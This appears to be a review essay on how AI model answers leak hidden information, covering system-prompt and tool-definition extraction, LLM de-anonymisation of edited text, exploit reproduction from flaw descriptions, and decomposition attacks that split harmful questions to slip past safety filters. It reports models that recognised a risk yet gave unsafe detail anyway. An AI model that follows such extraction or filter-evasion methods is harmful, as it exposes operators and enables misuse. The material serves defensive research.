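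Uppaal and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that abstract answers can keep the risky framing of the request and expose useful mechanisms, weak points or strategic information. In the café, the mechanism is that a stamped card proves only that somebody had the right stamp. The weak point is the standard design, and a strategy might be to fill the card gradually so that nobody notices. Each can be stated in one sentence without giving any steps, but a reader who knows them can often find the steps elsewhere.

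The benchmark gives some further support to this explanation. Models stayed safe across all three versions of a task most often when the task was to plan something or set out a procedure, and much less often when it was to explain something or troubleshoot a fault. Models may restrict plans and procedures more readily because these look risky, whereas an explanation can be harmful without looking like instructions.

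How much this matters depends on what the reader finds difficult. Forging a stamp is easy once someone has thought of it, so the general idea provides almost all the help they need. In laboratory biology, carrying out the work may be harder than choosing an approach. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and if so, an overview would help much less. But an explanation can be valuable to an expert who already has the practical skills. The examples of potentially hazardous information in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* include an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations, which is not a procedure. SecureBio's experts tested a variant of the model without content filters or learned refusals, so the example does not show how often the released model gives such answers.

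### Inconsistent answers and failures of judgement

Uppaal and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could change whether a response was safe. For each task, they compared a model's responses to five wordings of the dual-use prompt. On average, all five responses were safe in 53.24% of the sets, all five were unsafe in 21.39%, and the other 25.37% were mixed. A user who tried every wording would therefore get at least one unsafe answer in about 47% of the sets.

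The wording may not explain all of the mixed results. The researchers ran many of the models at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. This makes little difference to the risk, since a user can ask again. A user may also be able to combine several individually safe answers into something dangerous, which the benchmark does not test.

To find out why models gave unsafe answers, the researchers again showed each model the dual-use prompts it had failed on, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right response would be unrestricted, constrained or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they recorded a failure to detect the risk. Otherwise, they recorded a failure to act on a risk that it could recognise. Both kinds of failure were common, in proportions that varied widely between models. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe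 completion, more often recognised the risk and gave unsafe detail anyway.

Some of these failures to act may occur because a model correctly decides that a request needs a constrained answer, but writes a high-level one that still reveals the mechanism or the weak point. The test would record this as a failure to keep to the boundary, although the model did what it had learned to do. The developer would have to change how the model responds once it recognises a risk, because training it to recognise more risks would not correct this error.

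### How strong the evidence for reframing is

Uppaal and colleagues let the models respond freely and sorted the responses afterwards, so the comparison does not prove that reframing makes answers safer. Models may answer directly when a prompt looks harmless and vaguely when it looks dangerous, which would mean the high-level answers came from harder prompts. Reframing may be most common where a safer task is easy to find, and models that often reframe may also be more careful in other ways. The categories also somewhat favour reframing, because a response counts as reframing only if it moves to a safer task. A stronger experiment would have the same model answer each prompt in every mode.

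The grading is also uncertain. Uppaal and colleagues checked the grader against the four students on 120 prompts, using responses from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. On dual-use prompts, the grader's harm scores differed from the students' average by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single student typically differed from the average of the other three by 0.56 points. On average, the grader also scored harm 0.71 points lower than the students did, so the reported unsafe rates may be too low.

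An error of this size could easily account for the 6-point difference between high-level and direct answers. It could explain the 40-point advantage of reframing only if the grader treated the two kinds of answer very differently, which the researchers did not test. The students were not specialists and may have misjudged how useful a technical explanation would be to a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the 20 models tested, so one model graded its own answers and the other responded to prompts it had written.

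The prompts are synthetic, and each is a standalone message. Failures seem to be much rarer in everyday use. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on real questions about subjects such as health, money and security, and recorded dual-use failures in about 4.6% of responses. However, most of these questions had no obvious harmful use, and a response counted as a failure only if it contained operational material, such as working exploit code or step-by-step instructions for an illegal act. A high-level answer would almost never count as a failure under this definition, even if it revealed the mechanism.

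Neither benchmark measured whether the answers enabled anyone to do something they could not do before. A general answer may only repeat the first page of search results, and a grader might still call it unsafe. To measure the difference, researchers could take a harmless task like the stamp card and give one group a high-level answer, another a reframed answer, and a third only a search engine. They could then compare how many people in each group found a working method.

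## When an assistant describes its own tools, instructions and safeguards

A customer-service assistant needs its account-closing tool whenever a customer wants to close an account, whereas a model can answer most questions about chemistry without using the details of a dangerous technique. Even if the operator forbids the assistant to name the tool or quote its instructions, customers can still learn a good deal from how the assistant describes itself and what it does.

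### How the hidden text reaches the model

The company writes a system prompt and a definition of each tool. When a customer sends a message, the software combines it with the prompt, the definitions and any documents it has looked up, and passes the text to the model. The customer sees only the reply. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide for developers, uses the term "hidden context" for the parts that users are not meant to see.

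Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, write the process as a function:

reply = M(s, u),

where M is the model, s is the system prompt and u is the user's message. If s also includes the tool definitions, it covers most of what the operator wants to hide. The customer chooses u and sees the reply. Since the whole purpose of a system prompt is to change the replies, they inevitably carry some information about it.

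### What a general answer gives away

Suppose a customer asks what the assistant can do, and it replies, "I can check your orders, keep your details up to date and email you a confirmation." The reply shows that the assistant can read order data, write to customer records and send email, even though it doesn't name any tools. If the assistant then changes an address within seconds, the customer can also infer that no employee has to approve the change.

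MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, treats details about an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) as useful to attackers. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* explains that an attacker who knows an agent's tools knows what actions the agent can take and what else it can reach, such as a company's file store. The ability to send email is especially valuable because an attacker can use it to get data out. MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* adds that an agent's data sources can show its role and whether it is worth attacking. According to MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, attackers may get such details just by asking the agent what tools it has.

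Someone looking for a way to get data out often needs to know only the general kind of tool an assistant has, such as one that sends email, and not the function's exact name. Exact names matter more at a later stage. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker obtains the tool definitions but no passwords, and still gains concrete targets for further attacks.

OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the agent project's analysis of threats to its own software, rates the remaining risk from users asking about tools as low, although it lists no specific protection. That rating is reasonable if the tools are already publicly documented, or if knowing about a tool doesn't help anyone misuse it. Revealing the account-closing tool is dangerous mainly if the assistant would close an account for someone who doesn't own it.

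### Generic replies and the case against secrecy

Invicti recommends that assistants describe their features only in general terms. It also suggests a filter that blocks messages containing phrases such as "list tools" or "what can you do". But an honest customer might naturally start by asking "what can you do", so this filter would turn away people the assistant is supposed to help.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, tells developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker who learns the limit might try to bypass it. By OWASP's reasoning, the underlying fault is that the bank relies on the model to enforce the limit. If the bank's payment system rejected larger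 transactions itself, knowing the limit would not help an attacker exceed it.

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list that renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti's summary of the changes, the entry now covers any hidden operational context, not only the system prompt. SecureFlag's guide to the new category includes context an attacker infers or reconstructs, as well as text the attacker extracts. By that definition, a vague description that lets a customer work out the account-closing tool is an exposure, even if it doesn't repeat a word of the prompt.

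The two approaches are compatible up to a point. A generic reply takes little effort and may deter a casual attacker. But a company that assumes nobody knows its assistant can close accounts may neglect to check who owns an account before closing it.

Telling a model to keep a secret is also unreliable. Researchers tested ten agents in 20 scenarios with tools such as notes, a calendar and cloud storage. One entry contained a secret, and the system prompt told the agent not to disclose it. Every agent disclosed the secret under at least one type of attack. Extra defences reduced the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but every agent tested with them remained vulnerable.

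The researchers also put a secret directly into the system prompts of two Llama 3.1 models that had no tools. Neither model revealed it in response to 100 ordinary questions. Attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time on the smaller model and 22.4% on the larger one. When the secret was in a single connected tool instead, the rates were 20.3% and 63.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better.

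In another respect, the test may have been too easy. The secret was an arbitrary string that the agents never needed for their work, whereas an assistant has to use its tool definitions. The researchers also counted only the string itself as a leak, not hints about it.

### Two tests of how models describe safeguards

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) examined what models write about safeguards and internal systems. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in August and September 2025, with default settings and no tools.

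In the first test, each model wrote 50 reports. Schwarz asked for four parts in each: how a system filters input, how it enforces policy during a conversation, how it cleans up answers, and why the exact thresholds stay confidential. He scored all 150 reports as covering every part and as high-level, meaning that they gave no thresholds or other details that only a developer would need.

Signs of refusal appeared in 6% of DeepSeek's reports, 28% of Gemini's and 30% of GPT-4o's. Schwarz explains that his count included mild opening remarks, so a model could appear to decline and then write the whole report. An operator who counted these remarks as refusals would overestimate how much the model had withheld.

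The perfect scores warrant some caution. Schwarz had asked for high-level reports, so the models were partly following instructions. His categories also conflict in places. He marked all 50 of DeepSeek's reports as complete, but also marked four of them as substantially omitting parts he had requested. The "high-level" reports also varied widely. Gemini's used 500 terms from sensitive categories as examples of what filters block, compared with 80 in DeepSeek's and 20 in GPT-4o's.

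In the second test, the models were asked for a design instead of a description, and none refused. In 100 runs each, DeepSeek and Gemini produced a plausible internal design for a safety system every time, and GPT-4o did so 76 times. The designs included features such as reputation scores, thresholds for escalating a case, and hooks for auditing. In 39% of DeepSeek's runs, 45% of Gemini's and 6% of GPT-4o's, the models also added concrete items, such as configuration keys or the addresses at which software accepts requests.

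Schwarz argues that even an invented design can help an attacker by showing which checks to expect and where to probe, and he proposes limits on what models may say about such systems. This is plausible, but nobody tried to get past a real safeguard with one of these designs, so the tests don't show how much time an attacker would save. The tests were also run by one author on three models, and Schwarz presents the results as a snapshot of how those models behaved in August and September 2025.

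### Telling a leak from a plausible guess

Schwarz describes the models' output as a plausible reconstruction, which a model assembles from what it learned in training about how companies usually build such systems. He does not call the results leaks, because a leak would reveal something about how the actual system works. There is no evidence that the models could inspect their providers' safety software. Some of the details may still be correct, because many companies build similar systems.

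A pure reconstruction leaks 0 bits about the system it describes, because the model would have written the same thing whatever that system contained. It may still help a reader who knows little about the field. For example, the customer who spent an afternoon compiling a list of 64 possible functions could have got much of it from any chatbot in a minute.

The company can find out whether a reply reveals the assistant's real configuration or is a guess by changing the configuration and seeing whether the replies change. For example, it could run one copy of the assistant with the account-closing tool and one without, and ask both the same questions 100 times. Comparing a reply with the real configuration isn't enough, because a good guess will match it too.

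Suppose the copy with the tool mentions closing accounts in 60 replies, and the copy without it does so in 55. A reader who initially gave the tool a 50% chance of being present should raise that only to 52% (60 out of 115) after seeing such a reply, because the mention is mostly guesswork. If the copy without the tool mentions closing accounts in only five replies, the probability rises to 92% (60 out of 65), so the mention is a serious leak.

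The comparison has to include vague phrases as well as the tool's name, since a phrase like "I can help if you're leaving us" may also depend on whether the tool is there. The company should also run enough conversations to tell a real difference from chance. A simpler check is to put an invented word in the tool's description and search the replies for it. If the word appears, it almost certainly came from the hidden text, but the search misses paraphrases.

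An outside attacker can't switch the tool on and off, and may not know whether a confident description is true. This uncertainty gives the company some protection until the attacker tests the description.

### Hiding the prompt while keeping its function

Pape and colleagues accept that attackers will sometimes extract a system prompt, so they try to make the stolen text useless. Their method, *prompt obfuscation*, replaces the original prompt with one that a person can't understand but that makes the model behave almost the same way. Semantic obfuscation instead changes what the assistant tells the user.

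The method starts with a random prompt and a set of sample questions. An algorithm compares the model's answers under the random prompt with its answers under the original, changes the random prompt to bring the answers closer together, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the obfuscated prompt s′ that minimises

Σ ℓ(s, s′, u), summed over the sample questions u,

where ℓ measures how far the two sets of answers differ. It takes into account both the words the model produces and the probabilities it assigns to possible words.

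Pape and colleagues tried two versions. A *hard prompt* consists of ordinary tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The operator can inspect it and use it with a model that accepts only text, but each token brings its own meaning, which makes a good match harder to find. A *soft prompt* consists of the lists of numbers that the model uses internally to represent tokens. These numbers can take values that correspond to no token, so there may be no readable text to recover. Using a soft prompt requires access to that internal representation, which usually means running an open model.

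The soft version worked better, and its answers were about as good as the original prompt's on eight measures of similarity. The researchers then tried three ways of recovering the original prompt. The one that relied only on sending questions generally failed, as did one of the two that used full access to the model. The other recovered individual words but no meaningful text, and it required access to the obfuscated prompt's internal representation, which an ordinary customer would not have. The researchers acknowledge that their method may still leave some information in the prompt.

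This is useful protection for a company that wants to stop competitors copying its instructions. It does much less to hide what the assistant can do, because the obfuscated prompt is designed to preserve those abilities. If the original prompt led the assistant to tell customers about "a function that changes customer records", a successful replacement would lead it to say much the same, and the customer would have the same eight candidates as before.

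### What ordinary behaviour still reveals

OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of an assistant's rules by using it and watching the results, without seeing its prompt. One of its example prompts requires the same apology whenever a user asks about another user. A user who gets that apology for several questions about other users, but never for questions about their own account, can infer the rule.

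Researchers have also automated this kind of inference. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that reconstructed complex system prompts from a limited number of responses, which was possible because the responses retain traces of the instructions. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) presents a method that infers a hidden system prompt from several outputs, but it assumes the attacker has full access to the underlying model. That assumption is realistic if a company builds its assistant on a model anyone can download, but much less so if the model is private.

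*PTP* (Suhail and Naidu, 2026) removes this requirement by training a second model on reversed text generated by the first, so it learns to predict the previous token instead of the next. Given a response, the second model can then work backwards to a prompt that might have produced it. Many prompts can lead to the same response, so the method can produce several reconstructions, each of which makes the original model respond similarly.

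Different system prompts can produce similar responses, which makes the exact wording harder to recover. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what an assistant does, since those prompts are likely to describe similar behaviour. A long system prompt with several tool definitions may still be hard to recover, especially if most of the tools play no part in the responses the attacker has seen. More responses can help, and *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that weak evidence can accumulate over repeated interactions.

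*Just Ask* (2026), which extracted system prompts from deployed models, concludes that current technology cannot keep prompts secret. Even if it could, a customer could discover the account-closing tool by asking to close their own account. If the assistant requests a code from their phone and then confirms the closure, the customer also learns that the company requires a code first. The assistant could do all this without describing a tool.

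## What readers recover when names and details are removed

Researchers measure how much an edited text still reveals by giving it to a reader, usually a language model, and counting how many of the hidden details the reader guesses correctly. They then compare that count with a baseline, the number a reader would guess correctly without the text.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from clues scattered across their Reddit posts. Xin and colleagues later argued in *A False Sense of Privacy* that deleting identifiers changes only the surface of a text. The models in Staab and colleagues' study could use only the posts and what they had learned in training. Newer tests give the reader a search engine or a person's complete chat history, and examine the reader's errors more closely.

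### Naming the speaker of an interview

Wen and Li created AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, by telling a model to hint at identifying details instead of stating them. They then removed every person's name, the names of companies the speaker had founded, and the titles of works the speaker had written or directed, but speakers could still name companies where they were only employees. Of the facts that Wen and Li had collected about these people, 31% appeared outright in the interviews and another 22% were implied.

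The readers were language models, most of which could make up to ten web searches per transcript. Wen and Li told the models to name the speaker, and blocked search results from the Reddit forum where Wen and Li had found the speakers. The five most successful of the 15 set-ups named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the speakers. Wen and Li give no baseline, but someone without the transcript who guessed from a list of all 822 speakers would be right 0.12% of the time. A rise from 0.12% to 48.3% is a leakage of 8.6 bits. The models had no such list, so the actual leakage was probably higher.

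The models' confidence was also a good guide to which names were correct. In the six strongest set-ups with search, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, but 89% to 97% of the high-confidence ones were. Someone with thousands of transcripts could therefore ignore the less confident answers and still identify many people.

Success depended heavily on the speaker's profession. Averaged over the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li say professors were easier to identify because their university, research area and publications all appear in public indexes and together fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

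Wen and Li then further edited 143 of the transcripts whose speaker at least one set-up had identified. Before this editing, the average success rate on the sample was 75.1%. Software that masks the names of people, places and organisations lowered it to 62.0%, and the most successful model, Kimi K3, still named 85.3% of the speakers. The software changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a span of years. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 45.9%.

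Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the average to 34.2%. But some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

Success rates for ordinary interviewees are probably much lower. Wen and Li also searched for the speakers of 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names. They found 43 matches, or 3.4%, that appeared again when they repeated the search. Nobody has confirmed these identities, so some of the matches may be wrong, and the search may have missed other speakers.

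### Inferring traits from chatbot histories

A reader may also want to know what someone is like without needing a name. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They knew each person's age, gender and country. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to find and remove messages in which users directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave the same model each user's remaining messages, without the chatbot's answers, and had it predict three traits.

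The group sizes and the model's results for each group give these overall success rates:

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Llama 3.3 70B | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% | 0.9 bits |
| Age (four brackets) | 40% | 52% | 0.4 bits |
| Gender | 66% | 76% | 0.2 bits |

Zaman and Garimella report F1 scores, which combine what share of a group's members the model found with how often it was right when it named that group. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A conventional classifier scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was much better at guessing country but hardly better at guessing age.

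The result for country is hard to interpret. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they also removed the names of places and organisations, but in their methods section they write that they used this step only for a separate audit. If the names stayed in, a mention of Lagos or Karachi could have revealed the country. The language of the messages was another strong clue, since Portuguese pointed to Brazil.

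The model's mistakes followed a pattern. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, placed only about half of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. When it named a country outside the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes: it linked technical questions with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and contemporary interests with youth.

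Some of the correct guesses therefore probably came from assumptions about who usually asks such questions. When a person fits these assumptions, the model needs little text to guess correctly. In the cases where it settled on the right gender or country, the first 5% of the history was usually enough. For a woman who asks about Linux, the same assumptions may conceal her gender better than deleting messages did, but she is then subject to whatever the reader does based on the wrong guess.

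### Rebuilding text altered word by word

Software can also alter a text at random instead of deleting parts of it. *Word-level differential privacy* applies Dwork's standard to single words: the software replaces each one with a randomly chosen word that gives only limited evidence about the original. In symbols, for any two words x and x′ and any replacement z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = z],

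where M is the replacement procedure and d is the distance between the two words' meanings. A smaller ε makes the original words harder to tell apart.

This limit applies to each word separately, but a reader sees the whole text. Suppose someone writes "I take insulin for my diabetes", and the software changes "diabetes" to "arthritis" but happens to leave "insulin" alone. The word "arthritis" reveals little about the word it replaced, but a reader can infer "diabetes" from "insulin". The limits also add up over a text, so if each word in a 200-word review has an ε of 1, the whole review has an ε of 200. That allows a factor of e²⁰⁰, which rules out almost nothing.

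Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested how well language models could use contextual clues to restore text that software had altered. They told the models which method had altered the text and how strongly, and gave them three pairs of altered and original texts as examples. The clues in the altered text included unchanged words, replacements with related meanings, and the exact length of the original.

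One of their tests used 12,283 emails by 28 employees of the energy company Enron. The most frequent sender wrote about 8% of them, so always guessing that person would be right about that often. A classifier trained on unaltered emails identified the author of 38.0% of new ones. After a method called 1-Diffractor altered the new emails at its strictest setting, the classifier identified the author of only 8.7%, about the same as guessing. When GPT-4o mini reconstructed the altered emails, the figure rose to 29.2%, so the reconstruction undid most of the protection against this classifier.

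The model also recovered some of the meaning. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, one set of altered restaurant and shop reviews scored 0.42 against the originals, and GPT-4o mini's reconstructions scored 0.62. A different method altered the Enron emails much more heavily, and reconstruction raised their score only from 0.160 to 0.168. With so few correct clues left, the models tended to write fluent text around the wrong words.

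Reconstructing altered text sometimes improved privacy. The reviews came from ten authors, the most prolific of whom wrote 17% of them. A classifier trained on heavily altered reviews still recognised the author 73.5% of the time, even though little of the meaning was left. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the reviews, its accuracy fell to 25.6%, perhaps because the model replaced what remained of each author's style with its own.

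### Reproducing software flaws from their descriptions

Software flaws are a closer parallel to dangerous capabilities. A public notice about a flaw often explains what is wrong without including an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program, while an *exploit* uses it to gain something, such as access to protected data. A reader who builds an exploit from the notice has turned a general description into a working capability.

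Fang and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2024. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly disclosed flaws, whereas GPT-3.5 and open models exploited none. Researchers have to run the same test without the descriptions of the flaws to find out how much of such a result depends on them.

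*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,507 past flaws in open-source software. For each flaw, the agent had to write an input that crashed the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The agents always had the source code, and in the main test they also had a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. GPT-4.1 had rewritten these descriptions from the developers' notes on each repair. The descriptions typically gave the flaw's type, rough location and cause.

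*AgentXploit* (2026) reports a similar comparison for 72 flaws in AI agents. Its system either had to find the flaw before attacking it or received a description of the flaw and the aim of the attack.

The newest comparison is in *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents compiled versions of a program from before and after the repair, but withheld the source code. They disabled the models' safeguards and ran 50 tasks with and without a description.

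| Agent and goal | Also available | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trigger the flaw | Source code | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Purpose-built system, exploit the flaw | The target software | 59.3% | 88.0% |
| Kimi K3, trigger the flaw | Old and repaired programs | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6, trigger the flaw | Old and repaired programs | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6, produce an exploit | Old and repaired programs | 24% | 20% |

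The description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success but made no measurable difference to GPT-5.6, whose results with and without it differed by only two tasks out of 50. GPT-5.6 is a much stronger model, and a description reveals little to a reader who already has a better source. GPT-5.6 could compare the flawed program with the repaired one to see what the developers had changed. When Wijayadi and colleagues removed the repaired program in a separate test on 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 55% of the tasks instead of 90%, and produced an exploit in 10% instead of 25%.

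Current agents often succeed when given a short description and the code. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examines a run in which GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of Wang and colleagues' tasks. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) reports that its system, which starts from published notices, succeeded on 82.9% of one set of flaws and 54.3% of another. None of these figures has a matching run without the description, so some of the success may have come from the code alone. In all the comparisons in the table, the agents could also examine or run the vulnerable software. An attacker can usually do the same with open-source programs, but not with a company's private system.

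### Which results apply to capabilities

The percentages for people do not carry over to tools and techniques. A professor has one correct name and a public record that confirms it, whereas a company's private tool may not appear anywhere on the web. A search engine would help a reader much more with a widely documented technique. But the clues probably appear in similar places. If a company masks the name of its account-closing tool, the assistant can still mention when the tool applies and what happens afterwards, much as the masked interviews still contained roles and dates.

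Stereotypes should have the same effect here, so a reader who assumes that an assistant has the usual tools may overlook an unusual one. The operator can find out which tools are easy to guess by asking a model to list the assistant's likely tools before showing it any of the assistant's replies.

When Wen and Li's models missed a speaker who had appeared in their search results, they named somebody else 82% of the time. A wrong name doesn't help anyone looking for the speaker, and it may harm the person named. But a wrong guess about a software flaw can still work. Ding and Wu concluded, partly from a language model's review, that 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 successful inputs had triggered a different flaw from the intended one. They also found 27 descriptions broad enough to fit another flaw that the repair had left in place. An attacker who wants to break into a program may not care which flaw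 they use, so a test that counts only exact matches can underestimate the danger of a vague description.

However, an attacker may identify the right capability and still be unable to use it. On Wijayadi and colleagues' full set of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered the intended flaw in 88 but produced a working exploit in only 20. When the researchers rebuilt those 20 programs with standard protections, the model exploited only two. In *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that agents can now discover and confirm real flaws without human help, yet the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably changed. A laboratory technique may also require materials, equipment and practice, which none of these experiments tested.

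Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it was, at least in software. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported a best result of 22.0% on a sample of their tasks, while GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% on the full set. The barrier may not exist for an assistant's own tools, because the assistant can already use them and the customer only has to ask.

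## Answers that are harmless alone and revealing together

Someone talking to an assistant can ask follow-up questions to work out which tools it has. Suppose a customer knows only that the assistant has "a function that changes customer records", which leaves eight of the original 64 candidates. The customer asks whether people can undo the change themselves, and the assistant says they can't. Only two of the eight, closing an account and merging duplicate entries, fit this answer. The customer then asks how many records the function works on, and the assistant says one at a time, which rules out merging. The first answer leaked 3 bits, the second 2 and the third 1. The customer now has all 6 bits and knows that the assistant can close accounts, although no answer named the tool.

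A check of each answer on its own could easily miss this. Suppose 48 of the 64 functions work on one record at a time. The third answer would then leak only 0.4 bits to a customer who had heard nothing else. It leaked a full bit here because the earlier answers had already ruled out most of the functions it fits.

### How leakage adds up over a conversation

Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, describe how to combine several observations of the same secret. If the secret is x and neither answer influences the other, the probability of seeing both answers is

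p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x).

The reader can then apply Bayes' rule as before. One example is Crowds, a protocol for sending messages anonymously. When users move around, their connections break and they have to run the protocol again, which leaks more about who sent the message.

Even very weak evidence accumulates in this way. Suppose the assistant mentions closing accounts in 60% of its replies if it has the tool and in 55% if it doesn't. A customer learns almost nothing from one such mention. But if the tool is there, each reply provides about 0.007 bits of evidence for it on average, so after roughly 900 replies a customer who started at even odds could be 99% sure. A simple program could ask that many questions, though few people would. If the rates were 60% and 5%, about four replies would be enough.

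*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a general version of this calculation. An attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least log(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the average information that each query reveals. Halving I therefore doubles this minimum. In tests on seven models, which included attempts to extract system prompts, attackers needed about a thousand queries if they saw only the answers, about a hundred if they also saw the scores behind the model's choice of words, and a few dozen if they could read its full reasoning.

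### The inferential adversary

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make a model produce a forbidden output. Evaluators can score this attack by checking whether the output belongs to the forbidden set. An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a harmful question and can use any outputs that help. For example, someone who wants to defraud elderly people could ask which scams are common and how to gain a person's trust. A bank clerk or a carer might ask the same questions, and a model could reasonably answer them.

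To score an inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare how strongly the reader believes the correct answer before and after the conversation. They call the result *impermissible information leakage*, or IIL:

IIL = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)].

The logarithm measures the relative gain, as it does for leakage in bits. The researchers multiply it by the final belief because a ninefold increase from 0.1% to 0.9% is much less dangerous than one from 10% to 90%. With base-2 logarithms, the first increase scores 0.03 and the second 2.9.

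For the customer's three answers, the two measures give these totals:

| Latest answer | Functions that still fit | Leakage | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes customer records | 8 | 3 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Customers can't undo the change | 2 | 5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| It works on one record at a time | 1 | 6 bits | 6 bits |

A check that only allows or forbids each answer would probably allow all three. Measured by IIL, the last answer leaks the most, because it turns a 50/50 guess into certainty.

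### What the WMDP experiment found

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts did not consider the questions themselves dangerous, so the researchers kept only those that at least one of two safety filters flagged: 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on security. The protected model would not have answered any of these questions if asked directly.

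The reader, one of three small open models, first gave a probability for each answer option. It then split the question into smaller, apparently harmless ones and sent up to six of them to a much larger model. Filters checked the questions and replies and withheld anything they flagged. The reader then gave its probabilities again. The researchers left out questions on which the reader was already almost certain. For comparison, they ran PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a forbidden request until another answers it.

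On average, splitting the questions leaked more information than the jailbreak did, and the filters flagged it less often. It also worked against a model whose own WMDP score the researchers had cut from 66% to 37.5% through *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. In one case, the reader first gave the correct answer a probability of 10% and a wrong answer 84%. After three replies about general biology, it gave the correct answer 98.5%.

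An earlier version of the paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), used a somewhat different set of biology and chemistry questions and reports these average IIL scores:

| Reader and subject | Split questions | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

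For scale, a reader that went from four equally likely options to certainty would score 1.39 with natural logarithms, or 2 with base-2 logarithms. The differences between the two methods were all statistically significant except for Mistral 7B in chemistry. With split questions, the filters flagged fewer than 0.4 exchanges per attack on average, while the jailbreak with Mistral 7B triggered them once or twice.

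The method often failed when the smaller questions lacked necessary context, as with questions about what a particular program would print, or when the original question asked for a single fact that nothing else implied. These failures may be less common with current models, which are much better at planning a series of questions. But choosing among four options is far easier than producing a working method, so the scores don't show that the reader could have caused harm.

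In one of the jailbreak runs, the larger model wrote a research proposal on making a pathogen less dangerous, and the filters let it through. The reader worked out from the proposal what would make the pathogen more dangerous, and gave the correct answer a probability of 80%. Reframing a dangerous task as a safer one can therefore still reveal the dangerous answer if one task is the reverse of the other.

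### Limiting the total leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose that a defence should limit what a reader can learn from all the answers together. They call a defence a (k, ε)-*information censorship mechanism* if

max E[IIL after k answers] ≤ ε.

The maximum covers every reader the operator is worried about and every set of k questions that reader could ask. E is the average over the replies the system might give. Only belief in the harmful answer counts toward the limit, not confidence in something false or harmless.

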